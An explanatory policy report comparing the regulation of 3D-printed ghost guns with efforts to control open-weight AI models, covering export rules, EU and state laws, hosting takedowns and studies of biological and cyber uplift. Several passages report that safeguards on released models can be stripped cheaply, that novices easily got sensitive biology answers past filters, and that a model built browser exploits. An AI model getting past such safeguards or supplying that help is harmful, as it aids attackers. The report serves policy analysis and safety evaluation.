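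In most places, printed guns had made up for only a small part of the drop in kit guns by 2024. Across the 20 cities in Everytown's data, annual recoveries of printed guns grew by 293 in four years. Los Angeles alone recovered 474 fewer ghost guns in 2023 than in 2022. *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Lifesaving ATF Ghost Gun Rule*, published by Smoking Gun, a site critical of the gun industry, reports that the city's ghost gun recoveries have fallen 50% since 2022.

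In New York City, by contrast, recoveries of printed guns rose by 90 between 2023 and 2024, while recoveries of all other ghost guns fell by either 52 or 11, depending on which total for 2023 is right. On either total, the rise in printed guns more than offset the decline in kits. People may be turning to printing because other guns are hard to get in New York, or the police may have become better at identifying printed frames.

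Teenagers have fewer ways to replace a ghost gun kit than adults do, since federal law bars licensed dealers from selling pistols to anyone under 21. In Baltimore, 41% of the people arrested with ghost guns between January 2023 and April 2024 were under 21 or were arrested in a case that involved someone who was. Nationally, among the ghost guns that ATF traced to a person whose age police knew, the share traced to people under 25 rose from 33% in 2017–2021 to 39% in 2022–2023. If the rules save lives, the effect would probably appear first among young people.

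### Studies of deaths

*Tracking the Untraceable* (Newman, 2025), a student paper at Duke University, tries to measure the effect of ghost-gun laws on killings. Newman used data from 2013 to 2023 to compare gun homicide rates before and after nine states began to require serial numbers or background checks for gun parts. Newman controlled for each state's usual level of violence and for changes that affected all nine states in a given year, then attributed the remaining difference to the laws.

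| Outcome after a state law | Change per 100,000 people a year | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | −1.28 | −30% |
| Homicides without a gun | +0.22 | +14% |
| All homicides | −1.07 | −18% |

A 30% fall in gun homicides is far too large to believe. Ghost guns made up about 18% of recovered crime guns in California at their peak and much less in most other states. Even if a law had removed every ghost gun and no killer had found another weapon, gun homicides should have fallen by less than 30%, unless killers favoured ghost guns much more than other criminals did.

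Newman also doubts the size of the estimated reduction and suggests that the cautious end of the estimate is more credible. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 2.40 homicides per 100,000 people to a fall of 0.15, or about 4%. A 4% reduction is more plausible, but the interval is not a reason to prefer it, because a confidence interval allows for chance and not for a flaw in the study's design. If something other than the laws pushed homicides down, both ends of the interval overstate the laws' effect.

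The study's design is flawed because all nine states had laws by the middle of 2022, leaving no state without a law to compare them with in 2023. Six of the nine laws began between October 2021 and June 2022, close to the peak of the pandemic surge in killings. A law passed at a peak tends to look effective because violence usually falls afterwards anyway. If the surge was worse in those six states than in the three that acted earlier, we would expect killings to fall further there even without the laws. The federal rule also came within months of most of these laws.

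Other results in the paper fit the theory badly. Newman expected ghost-gun laws to help young people most but found no significant effect on gun homicides among those aged 12 to 20. Gun homicides in California also fell relative to the rest of the country from 2017 to 2019, as ghost guns were becoming common there. The rise in killings without guns could mean that some killers switched weapons, or that the model does not account for some other change.

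A peer-reviewed study published in January 2026 looked at deaths in California's counties from 2014 to 2023. Each additional 20 ghost guns recovered by police per 100,000 people was associated with a 6.4% higher gun suicide rate the following year, according to NYU GPH's *New Research* (2026). An increase of 20 is large, since California's peak year works out to about 28 per 100,000. The researchers found no significant link with gun homicides or gun deaths overall.

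The suicide result is plausible, because a kit let someone in a crisis get a gun without a waiting period. But the study measured an association and didn't test a law. Recoveries depend on police practices as well as how many ghost guns people own, and a county where recoveries and suicides both rose might have had other problems that contributed to the link. The study found no link with homicide, which weakens the case for kit rules mainly as a way to reduce murder. This doesn't show that the rules had no effect, since a small effect would be very hard to detect in county data.

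*Ghost guns and crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024) compares patterns in recovered ghost guns and the crimes connected with them in two California cities. It helps describe the problem but doesn't estimate the effect of any law.

A rough calculation shows that a real benefit could be too small to notice in homicide rates. Based on ghost guns' share of crime guns, California had about 60,000 crime guns in 2021. By 2023, the number of ghost guns had fallen by about 2,500, or about 4% of that total. If ghost guns are about as likely as other guns to be used in a killing, gun homicides would fall by about 4% if nobody switched to another weapon, and by less if some people did. A fall of 2% or 3% would still save dozens of lives a year in a state as big as California, but homicide rates changed by much more than that from year to year during and after the pandemic.

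Fewer ghost guns may also make killers easier to catch, an effect that none of these studies measures. If a killer uses a shop-bought gun instead of one built from a kit, police can use its serial number to trace it to its first buyer.

### Export control, file bans and takedowns

None of these counts and studies isolates the effect of export control, state bans on sharing gun files, or takedowns, and doing so would be difficult with these data. The State Department acted against the Liberator in 2013 and New Jersey banned file-sharing in 2018, but Everytown's city figures for printed guns start in 2020, so they can't be used to compare the periods before and after either measure.

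Most recovered ghost guns came from kits, so neither New Jersey's sevenfold rise nor the later fall elsewhere shows whether file bans work. A fair test would compare printed guns in New Jersey with those in similar states that had no ban, and would have to account for files that residents downloaded from elsewhere.

The restrictions didn't make gun files scarce, though they may have kept some people from finding them. The surge in new designs in 2021 and 2022 happened while export controls on gun files were in force. Everytown found a popular site that claimed more than 15,000 downloads of one printable pistol and more than 11,000 of a conversion device.

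Better evidence on kits may come from Virginia, where the governor approved a ban on ghost guns in April 2026. The federal rule had been in force for more than three years by then, so a change in Virginia that didn't occur in neighbouring states would be easier to attribute to the state's law. The comparison would be less clear if the ban also stopped buyers from taking kits into those states.

| Measure | Best evidence | Strength |
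|---|---|---|
| Federal kit rule, the state laws of 2021–2023 and lawsuits, taken together | Ghost guns fell 23% in California from 2021 to 2023 while other crime guns held steady; Polymer80 guns fell 43% across surveyed cities from 2022 to 2024 | Moderate that they reduced kit guns; weak that they reduced deaths |
| State kit laws before 2021 | Recoveries kept rising for years in New Jersey and Hartford | Weak, but suggests that a state acting alone achieves little |
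| Export control of gun files | Designs multiplied online while the controls were in force | No estimate of the effect on crime |
| State bans on sharing files | No comparison of printed guns in states with and without a ban | No estimate of the effect on crime |
| Takedowns by file-hosting sites | Manhattan prosecutors found that many files they had identified on Thingiverse were gone | Weak that files became harder to find; no estimate of the effect on crime |
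| Federal ban on conversion devices | Recoveries rose sevenfold in 17 cities from 2020 to 2024 | Good evidence that the ban didn't stop their spread; none on what would have happened without it |
| Blocking software in printers | Laboratory tests only, since no sales ban has begun | None yet |

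## Attempts to control released model weights

Governments have had much less time to regulate open-weight AI than printable guns. The United States has no general ban on publishing model weights. Its officials have used export law against closed models, told federal agencies to stop using some Chinese models, and asked developers to let the government examine new models before release. The European Union legally requires testing of the most capable models. Hosting sites have also removed some models on their own initiative, with mixed results.

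### The January 2025 export rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the first American export control written specifically for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry to its control list, ECCN 4E091, for "closed-weight" models that had both civilian and military uses and took at least 10^26 computational operations to train. A developer would generally have needed a licence to send such weights to a data centre abroad, with exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries.

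Published weights were exempt because the Export Administration Regulations don't cover published software. The National Law Review, a legal news site, describes two more exemptions, both of which depended on the best published model.

One exemption covered any closed model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced open-weight model. In a hypothetical case where that open-weight model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 would be exempt, even though it was well above the original threshold.

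The other exemption covered private versions of published models, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. In the same example, a company could add up to 10^26 operations of its own training without a licence.

Commerce let the threshold rise this way because licensing a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. But any publisher, including a Chinese company, could raise the threshold for everyone by releasing a bigger model. An American developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign data centre could have published them worldwide without a licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticizes the rule for leaving most open-weight development uncontrolled. By contrast, Commerce still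 controls gun files after they are posted.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before companies had to start complying, so there was no time to see whether the control on weights worked. The administration promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that it did not make clear what form the replacement would take or when it would arrive.

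### The letter to Anthropic

Commerce returned to export law a year later. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

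Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got the added safeguards in return, so the reversal isn't clear evidence that the controls failed.

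The episode resembles the State Department's 2013 letter to Defense Distributed. Both times, officials interpreted an existing export law in a new way and the recipient complied at once. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, describes the 2026 controls as "unprecedented". The legal theory was harder to defend this time because a foreigner who downloaded the Liberator received the file itself, whereas someone who uses a closed model receives only answers to their questions, not the weights. The controls ended before a court had much time to consider whether such use is an export.

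Unlike Defense Distributed, Anthropic could comply fully. Once the company switched the models off, nobody outside it could use them, and it could switch them on again when the controls ended. If Anthropic had published the weights, complying with the same letter would have removed only the official copy.

### What export law can do about public weights

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering putting Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI on the Entity List and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The treasury secretary also said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

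Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American goods, software or technology to foreign organizations on the Entity List. Adding Moonshot AI to the list could make it harder for the company to get chips to train its next model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3.

According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already on the Entity List when it released a new open-weight model that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, identified as the most capable yet at cyber tasks. The listing may have slowed Zhipu down, but it didn't prevent the release. As of October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, according to the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking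 Action* (Zhou, 2026).

Commerce could also keep published model weights under export control by writing an exception like the one it wrote for gun files. An American host would then need a licence to offer them to foreigners. But export law restricts what leaves the country, so it would not cover someone in Ohio downloading a model from a server in China. Just Security, a legal-affairs site, published an argument that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the point of open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The gun-file exception also does little about domestic misuse.

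An outright ban on downloading might not survive in court. Sharma doubts that it would be lawful and points out that Congress has limited only the government's own use of Chinese models. Two possible obstacles are the First Amendment and the exemption for "informational materials" in the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions. Judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok.

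Export controls work better on chips, which are physical and scarce. On November 16, 2026, Commerce issued a rule on remote access to American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries' data centres. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China and Russia must now identify their end users. Commerce also added licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. The rule could delay future Chinese models, open or closed. For models that are already public, it can only make it harder for some foreign users to rent the servers the largest ones need.

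China's government has far more power over Chinese weights than Washington does, because it can give Moonshot AI orders before a release. Sharma notes that Beijing is reportedly considering its own export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models. Such controls could quickly shrink the supply of new Chinese open-weight models, though Beijing's reasons for adopting them may have little to do with misuse.

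### Duties before release

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the United States government not to restrict the publication of model weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if models crossed them. President Biden had requested the report in an October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. NTIA's advice was not binding and is now mainly of historical interest.

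The current federal policy dates from June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Developers have some reason to take part, since Commerce showed with its June letter to Anthropic that it can take a closed model off the market overnight.

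Reviewing a model before release is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. If the government turned its review into a formal licence, it would face the free-speech argument that Defense Distributed has made about gun files. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any such system, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech.

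California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, relies on disclosure. Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train must publish a report before they release a new model. Releasing weights counts as releasing a model, since the law covers giving a model to others to copy or modify. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation by these larger developers, but it can't refuse permission for a release.

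New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The EU's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, it has presumed that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

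That difference in thresholds could decide which laws apply to Kimi K3. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight in use for each token, or fragment of text. K3 uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would pass the EU threshold after roughly 16 trillion tokens and the California and New York threshold after roughly 160 trillion. Moonshot AI trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Despite its size, K3 could easily be above the EU threshold and far below the one in the two states.

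The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can tell it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can recall a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back weights it has published.

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that supply the European market and requires them to appoint a representative in the EU. A Chinese company with customers in Europe has a reason to comply, but a company with no business there could ignore a fine. The Commission's guidelines partly cover this gap. If a developer clearly excludes Europe when it releases a model, a company that later builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties.

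These rules don't cover most people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Mistral's Large 4, which took nearly six million chip-hours to train, the threshold would be almost two million. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $3,000 would buy 1,000 chip-hours. The rule sensibly exempts ordinary businesses that adapt a model, but it also exempts nearly everyone who removes safeguards. Özcan and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they wrote that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for the risks of open weights.

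### Limits on who may use a model

Congress and federal agencies have found it easier to restrict the government's own use of models, since an agency can decide what it buys. A defence bill in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove models from the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems within 30 days. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security used a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases to tell civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them. According to Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), the order covers other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's models but doesn't apply to private businesses or individuals.

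Two pending proposals would go further. A House bill introduced on October 1 would bar federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on them. The Senate's proposed defence bill would cover models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu. Zhou reports that it would also cover "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from a restricted one, for instance by fine-tuning it or merging it with another. Without that provision, a contractor could slightly alter a restricted model, rename it and sell it to the Pentagon. Officials would still have to decide how much of the original must remain for a model to count as derivative, which is similar to ATF's problem with unfinished frames.

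On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also called for a national effort to build American open-weight models and for an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product.

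The chairs compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a removal programme that cost about $5 billion. But according to the report, a model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, because a company can rename it and put it inside another product.

Companies may not have a purchase record either, because the models are free to download. Airbnb uses modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and another to summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer. A bill of materials would still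 help with companies that fill it in honestly.

DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. The estimate supports the chairs' warning about dependence and suggests that a ban on business use would burden the companies that obeyed it.

Rules on government use address some of the chairs' concerns much better than others. They can keep a model that might be unreliable or biased out of a power company's control room. The risk of user data going to China is smaller than it may sound, since the committees say that running a model on American servers substantially reduces it. But the chairs also warn about the cyber capabilities that Chinese developers give away, and these rules wouldn't stop a criminal from using Zhipu's model to write an attack.

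### Removals by hosting sites

Hosting sites can remove a model after release without waiting for a new law. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an internet forum full of racist abuse. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies kept circulating elsewhere.

In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on BitTorrent. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to hosting sites and got some copies and download tools removed, but the weights remained available, as the Liberator files had ten years earlier.

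Models for sexual deepfakes are a larger and more recent test. Many are small add-ons that make an image model reproduce a particular person's face and body. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

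Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, but it allowed models that could produce them. In May 2025, under pressure from its card payment processors, it banned models of real people. The processors could threaten Civitai's income immediately, which gave them more influence than a prosecutor with no clear law to enforce.

Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, about one-seventh of the Oxford count. This comparison is very rough because the two counts cover different dates and sites, and 404 Media can't have found every copy. Still, it suggests that many models became harder to find, although thousands were soon available again on a mainstream site.

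The evidence on Civitai's ban is a little better than the evidence on Thingiverse, because someone looked for copies of the banned models. But nobody has measured whether fewer people made deepfakes. A person determined to target a classmate or colleague probably never relied on Civitai, since nobody would have uploaded a model of someone who isn't famous. Making that kind of deepfake requires the base image model, a training program and some photographs, and the ban removed none of them.

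American law regulates the resulting images more than the models. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't require a site to remove the model that produced the image.

The European Union now bans the tools as well. Its ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make naked or sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on December 2, 2026, the European Commission announced that month. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The EU added it to the AI Act's prohibited practices, for which companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

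An app needs customers, advertising and usually a way to take payments, so regulators can find the company behind it and app stores can remove it. It is harder to apply the ban to weights alone. The AI Act's list of prohibited practices applies to "AI systems", which combine a model with the other software needed to use it, and a general image model also has many lawful uses. Someone who runs a downloaded model for purely personal purposes is generally outside the Act, although making or sharing the images may be a crime under national law.

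### Who each measure can reach

The table covers the main measures, including those that governments have withdrawn or are only considering.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Who is out of reach | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 export rule (withdrawn) | Companies exporting the weights of large closed models | Anyone who publishes weights | Before weights leave the country |
| June 2026 letter to Anthropic (lifted) | Anthropic | Other developers, and anyone with downloaded weights | After launch, but only on models that Anthropic still controlled |
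| Entity List | Suppliers of the listed developer | People who download the developer's models | Before the developer's next release |
| Order making hosts liable (under consideration) | American hosting companies | Foreign hosts, BitTorrent users and people with copies | After release |
| Federal framework for early access | Nobody, on paper | Developers that decline to take part | Before release |
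| California's and New York's laws | Developers above the computing threshold, with more duties for the largest | Developers below the threshold and, in practice, foreign ones with no American business | Mostly before release, with incident reports afterwards |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Developers that supply the European market | In practice, developers with no business there, and most people who alter a model | Before and after release |
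| Federal purchasing rules | Agencies and their suppliers | Private users, including attackers | After release |
| Removal by a hosting site | The site's users | Other sites and people with copies | After release |
| EU nudification ban | Companies that offer or use such systems in Europe | People who run a model privately | Usually after the underlying weights are public |

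## How much a released model adds to a would-be attacker's ability

Few of the measures governments have tried can stop someone who has already downloaded a model. How much harm results depends on the model's marginal uplift, the number of people who would use it in an attack, and the damage each successful attack would do:

added harm = attempts × change in success rate × harm per success

The table works through two invented cases, with all figures for one year.

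| | Common, less deadly attack | Rare, catastrophic attack |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 10,000 | 100 |
| Success rate without the model | 90% | 0.01% |
| Success rate with the model | 92% | 0.03% |
| Extra successful attacks | 200 | 0.02 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected extra deaths | 20 | 20,000 |

In the second case, the model adds only about a 1 in 50 chance per year of one more successful attack, but the expected deaths are a thousand times higher than in the first case. The model would have no visible effect in 49 years out of 50, so a lack of past attacks is weak evidence that such a model is safe.

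The formula assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. If the model also raised attempts in the second case from 100 to 150, expected deaths would rise by 35,000 instead of 20,000, from 10,000 to 45,000.

A trial could not directly measure a change from 0.01% to 0.03%, because it would be unethical and would need roughly 80,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably. Researchers instead test harmless stand-ins for parts of an attack, or ask experts to score written plans.

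### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology. Active Site, a research group, ran the test in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them the internet plus the best large language models (LLMs, the kind behind chatbots) of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

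Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

AI users did better on some of the tasks. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

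The trial was too small to settle the question because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

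A modest uplift can still matter when the possible harm is very large. The trial doesn't show that the 1.4-fold estimate applies to a whole attack, but if it did, the success rate in the catastrophic example would rise from 0.01% to about 0.014%, adding about 4,200 expected deaths.

### Why the novices failed

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

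*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the participants' chat logs and notebooks. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right fragments from a supplied set before doing any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right ones. But many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted.

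The models had often given wrong advice on this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. That is a good reason to expect more uplift now, but only another laboratory trial could show how much better people do with the improved advice. The 41% may also overstate the novices' bench skills, since those who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with.

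Other researchers doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this view, since more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which the organizers had expected to be hard. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence of tasks.

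The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. There are fewer such people, but they start with a higher chance of success.

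Automation may eventually reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. A simulation leaves out spills, contamination and faulty equipment, so it can't replace a trial in a real laboratory.

A large uplift in the laboratory might not raise the overall risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

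### Answers and plans on paper

AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

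Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation as Active Site did, but their participants and tasks were different, so the exact size of the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 doesn't mean much. Still, the gap suggests that a high score on written questions overstates how much a model helps someone in a laboratory.

Having experts score attack plans covers more of the steps in an attack, from getting materials to avoiding the police. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model this way in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The plans came from 527 non-experts. Some used the model, some used only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used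 the model.

Amazon's researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard, although experts rated 19% of the biological plans written with the model's help as reflecting expert-level instruction.

The standard makes false alarms unlikely, but a model that greatly improved new plans and did little for revised ones could pass. When a weapon might kill very large numbers of people, missing a real increase in an attacker's ability is worse than raising a false alarm.

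Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model further and updating its content filter, and the model then passed a second test. A developer that publishes weights can't rely on a content filter, because the people who download the model decide whether to run one.

The newest trial, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), compared two open-weight models from the second half of 2026: Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Twenty people without a science background, ten using each model, had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria.

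| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person using Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI treats the score as an outlier. With so few people, one high score can't show that Kimi K3 is more dangerous in general. But a catastrophic attack needs only one capable person, so the highest score may matter more than the median.

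Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros are consistent with that, but the trial couldn't measure how much either model added because it had no group working without AI. It only compared Beam with a model that people could already download.

Beam answered 61% of questions correctly on a written test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, about twice an expert benchmark of 31%. That was the highest score among the 13 open-weight models tested, but only slightly above Kimi K3's 60%. Reflection AI therefore rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which under its policy means no material increase over comparable open-weight models. By that definition, a dangerous model could be rated "Limited" if comparable open-weight models were just as dangerous.

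### OpenAI's worst-case test

Safeguards in released weights can be removed, so testing a model as published can miss what an attacker could do with it. Before releasing the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore altered the larger one to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, in which OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. OpenAI kept the altered versions private.

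The altered model refused almost no requests. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and led by a single point on that one. It also scored below o3 in hacking. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level, the point at which a model could give novices meaningful help with a known biological threat.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered model with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The altered model was generally the most capable in biology, often by a small margin. On a set of outside tests, it scored about three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model that could browse the web. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model didn't reach "High" in either area.

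OpenAI hadn't altered the competing models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The larger weakness is that the test measured only what one company could get out of the weights in 2025. The weights will remain available, and someone with better training methods may get more out of them later.

The test is still much more informative than a refusal score. Beam declined 64.6% of high-risk biology requests in one refusal test, the second-highest rate among the 13 models, and most of the others declined fewer than 36%. Those figures matter mainly for ordinary users who run the model unmodified.

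### Attacks that need only a computer

In cyberattacks, the gap between answering a question and causing harm is much smaller. *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group Epoch AI's work on the subject, includes an October 2026 test of Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before the browser update reaches users, and that code can reveal the flaw. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

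The result shows what the model can do, but not how much it adds to an attacker's ability, because Epoch AI didn't compare it with people working without AI. Skilled attackers could already study fixes by hand, so the model may mainly make their work faster and cheaper. It may give less skilled people an ability they never had.

No step requires a laboratory or physical materials. But victims still have to open a malicious page, and a browser that updates quickly may no longer have the flaw by the time they do.

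### How long a restriction would matter

Keeping a model's weights private prevents harm only until people can download another model that is about as useful to an attacker. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that takes.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
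| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
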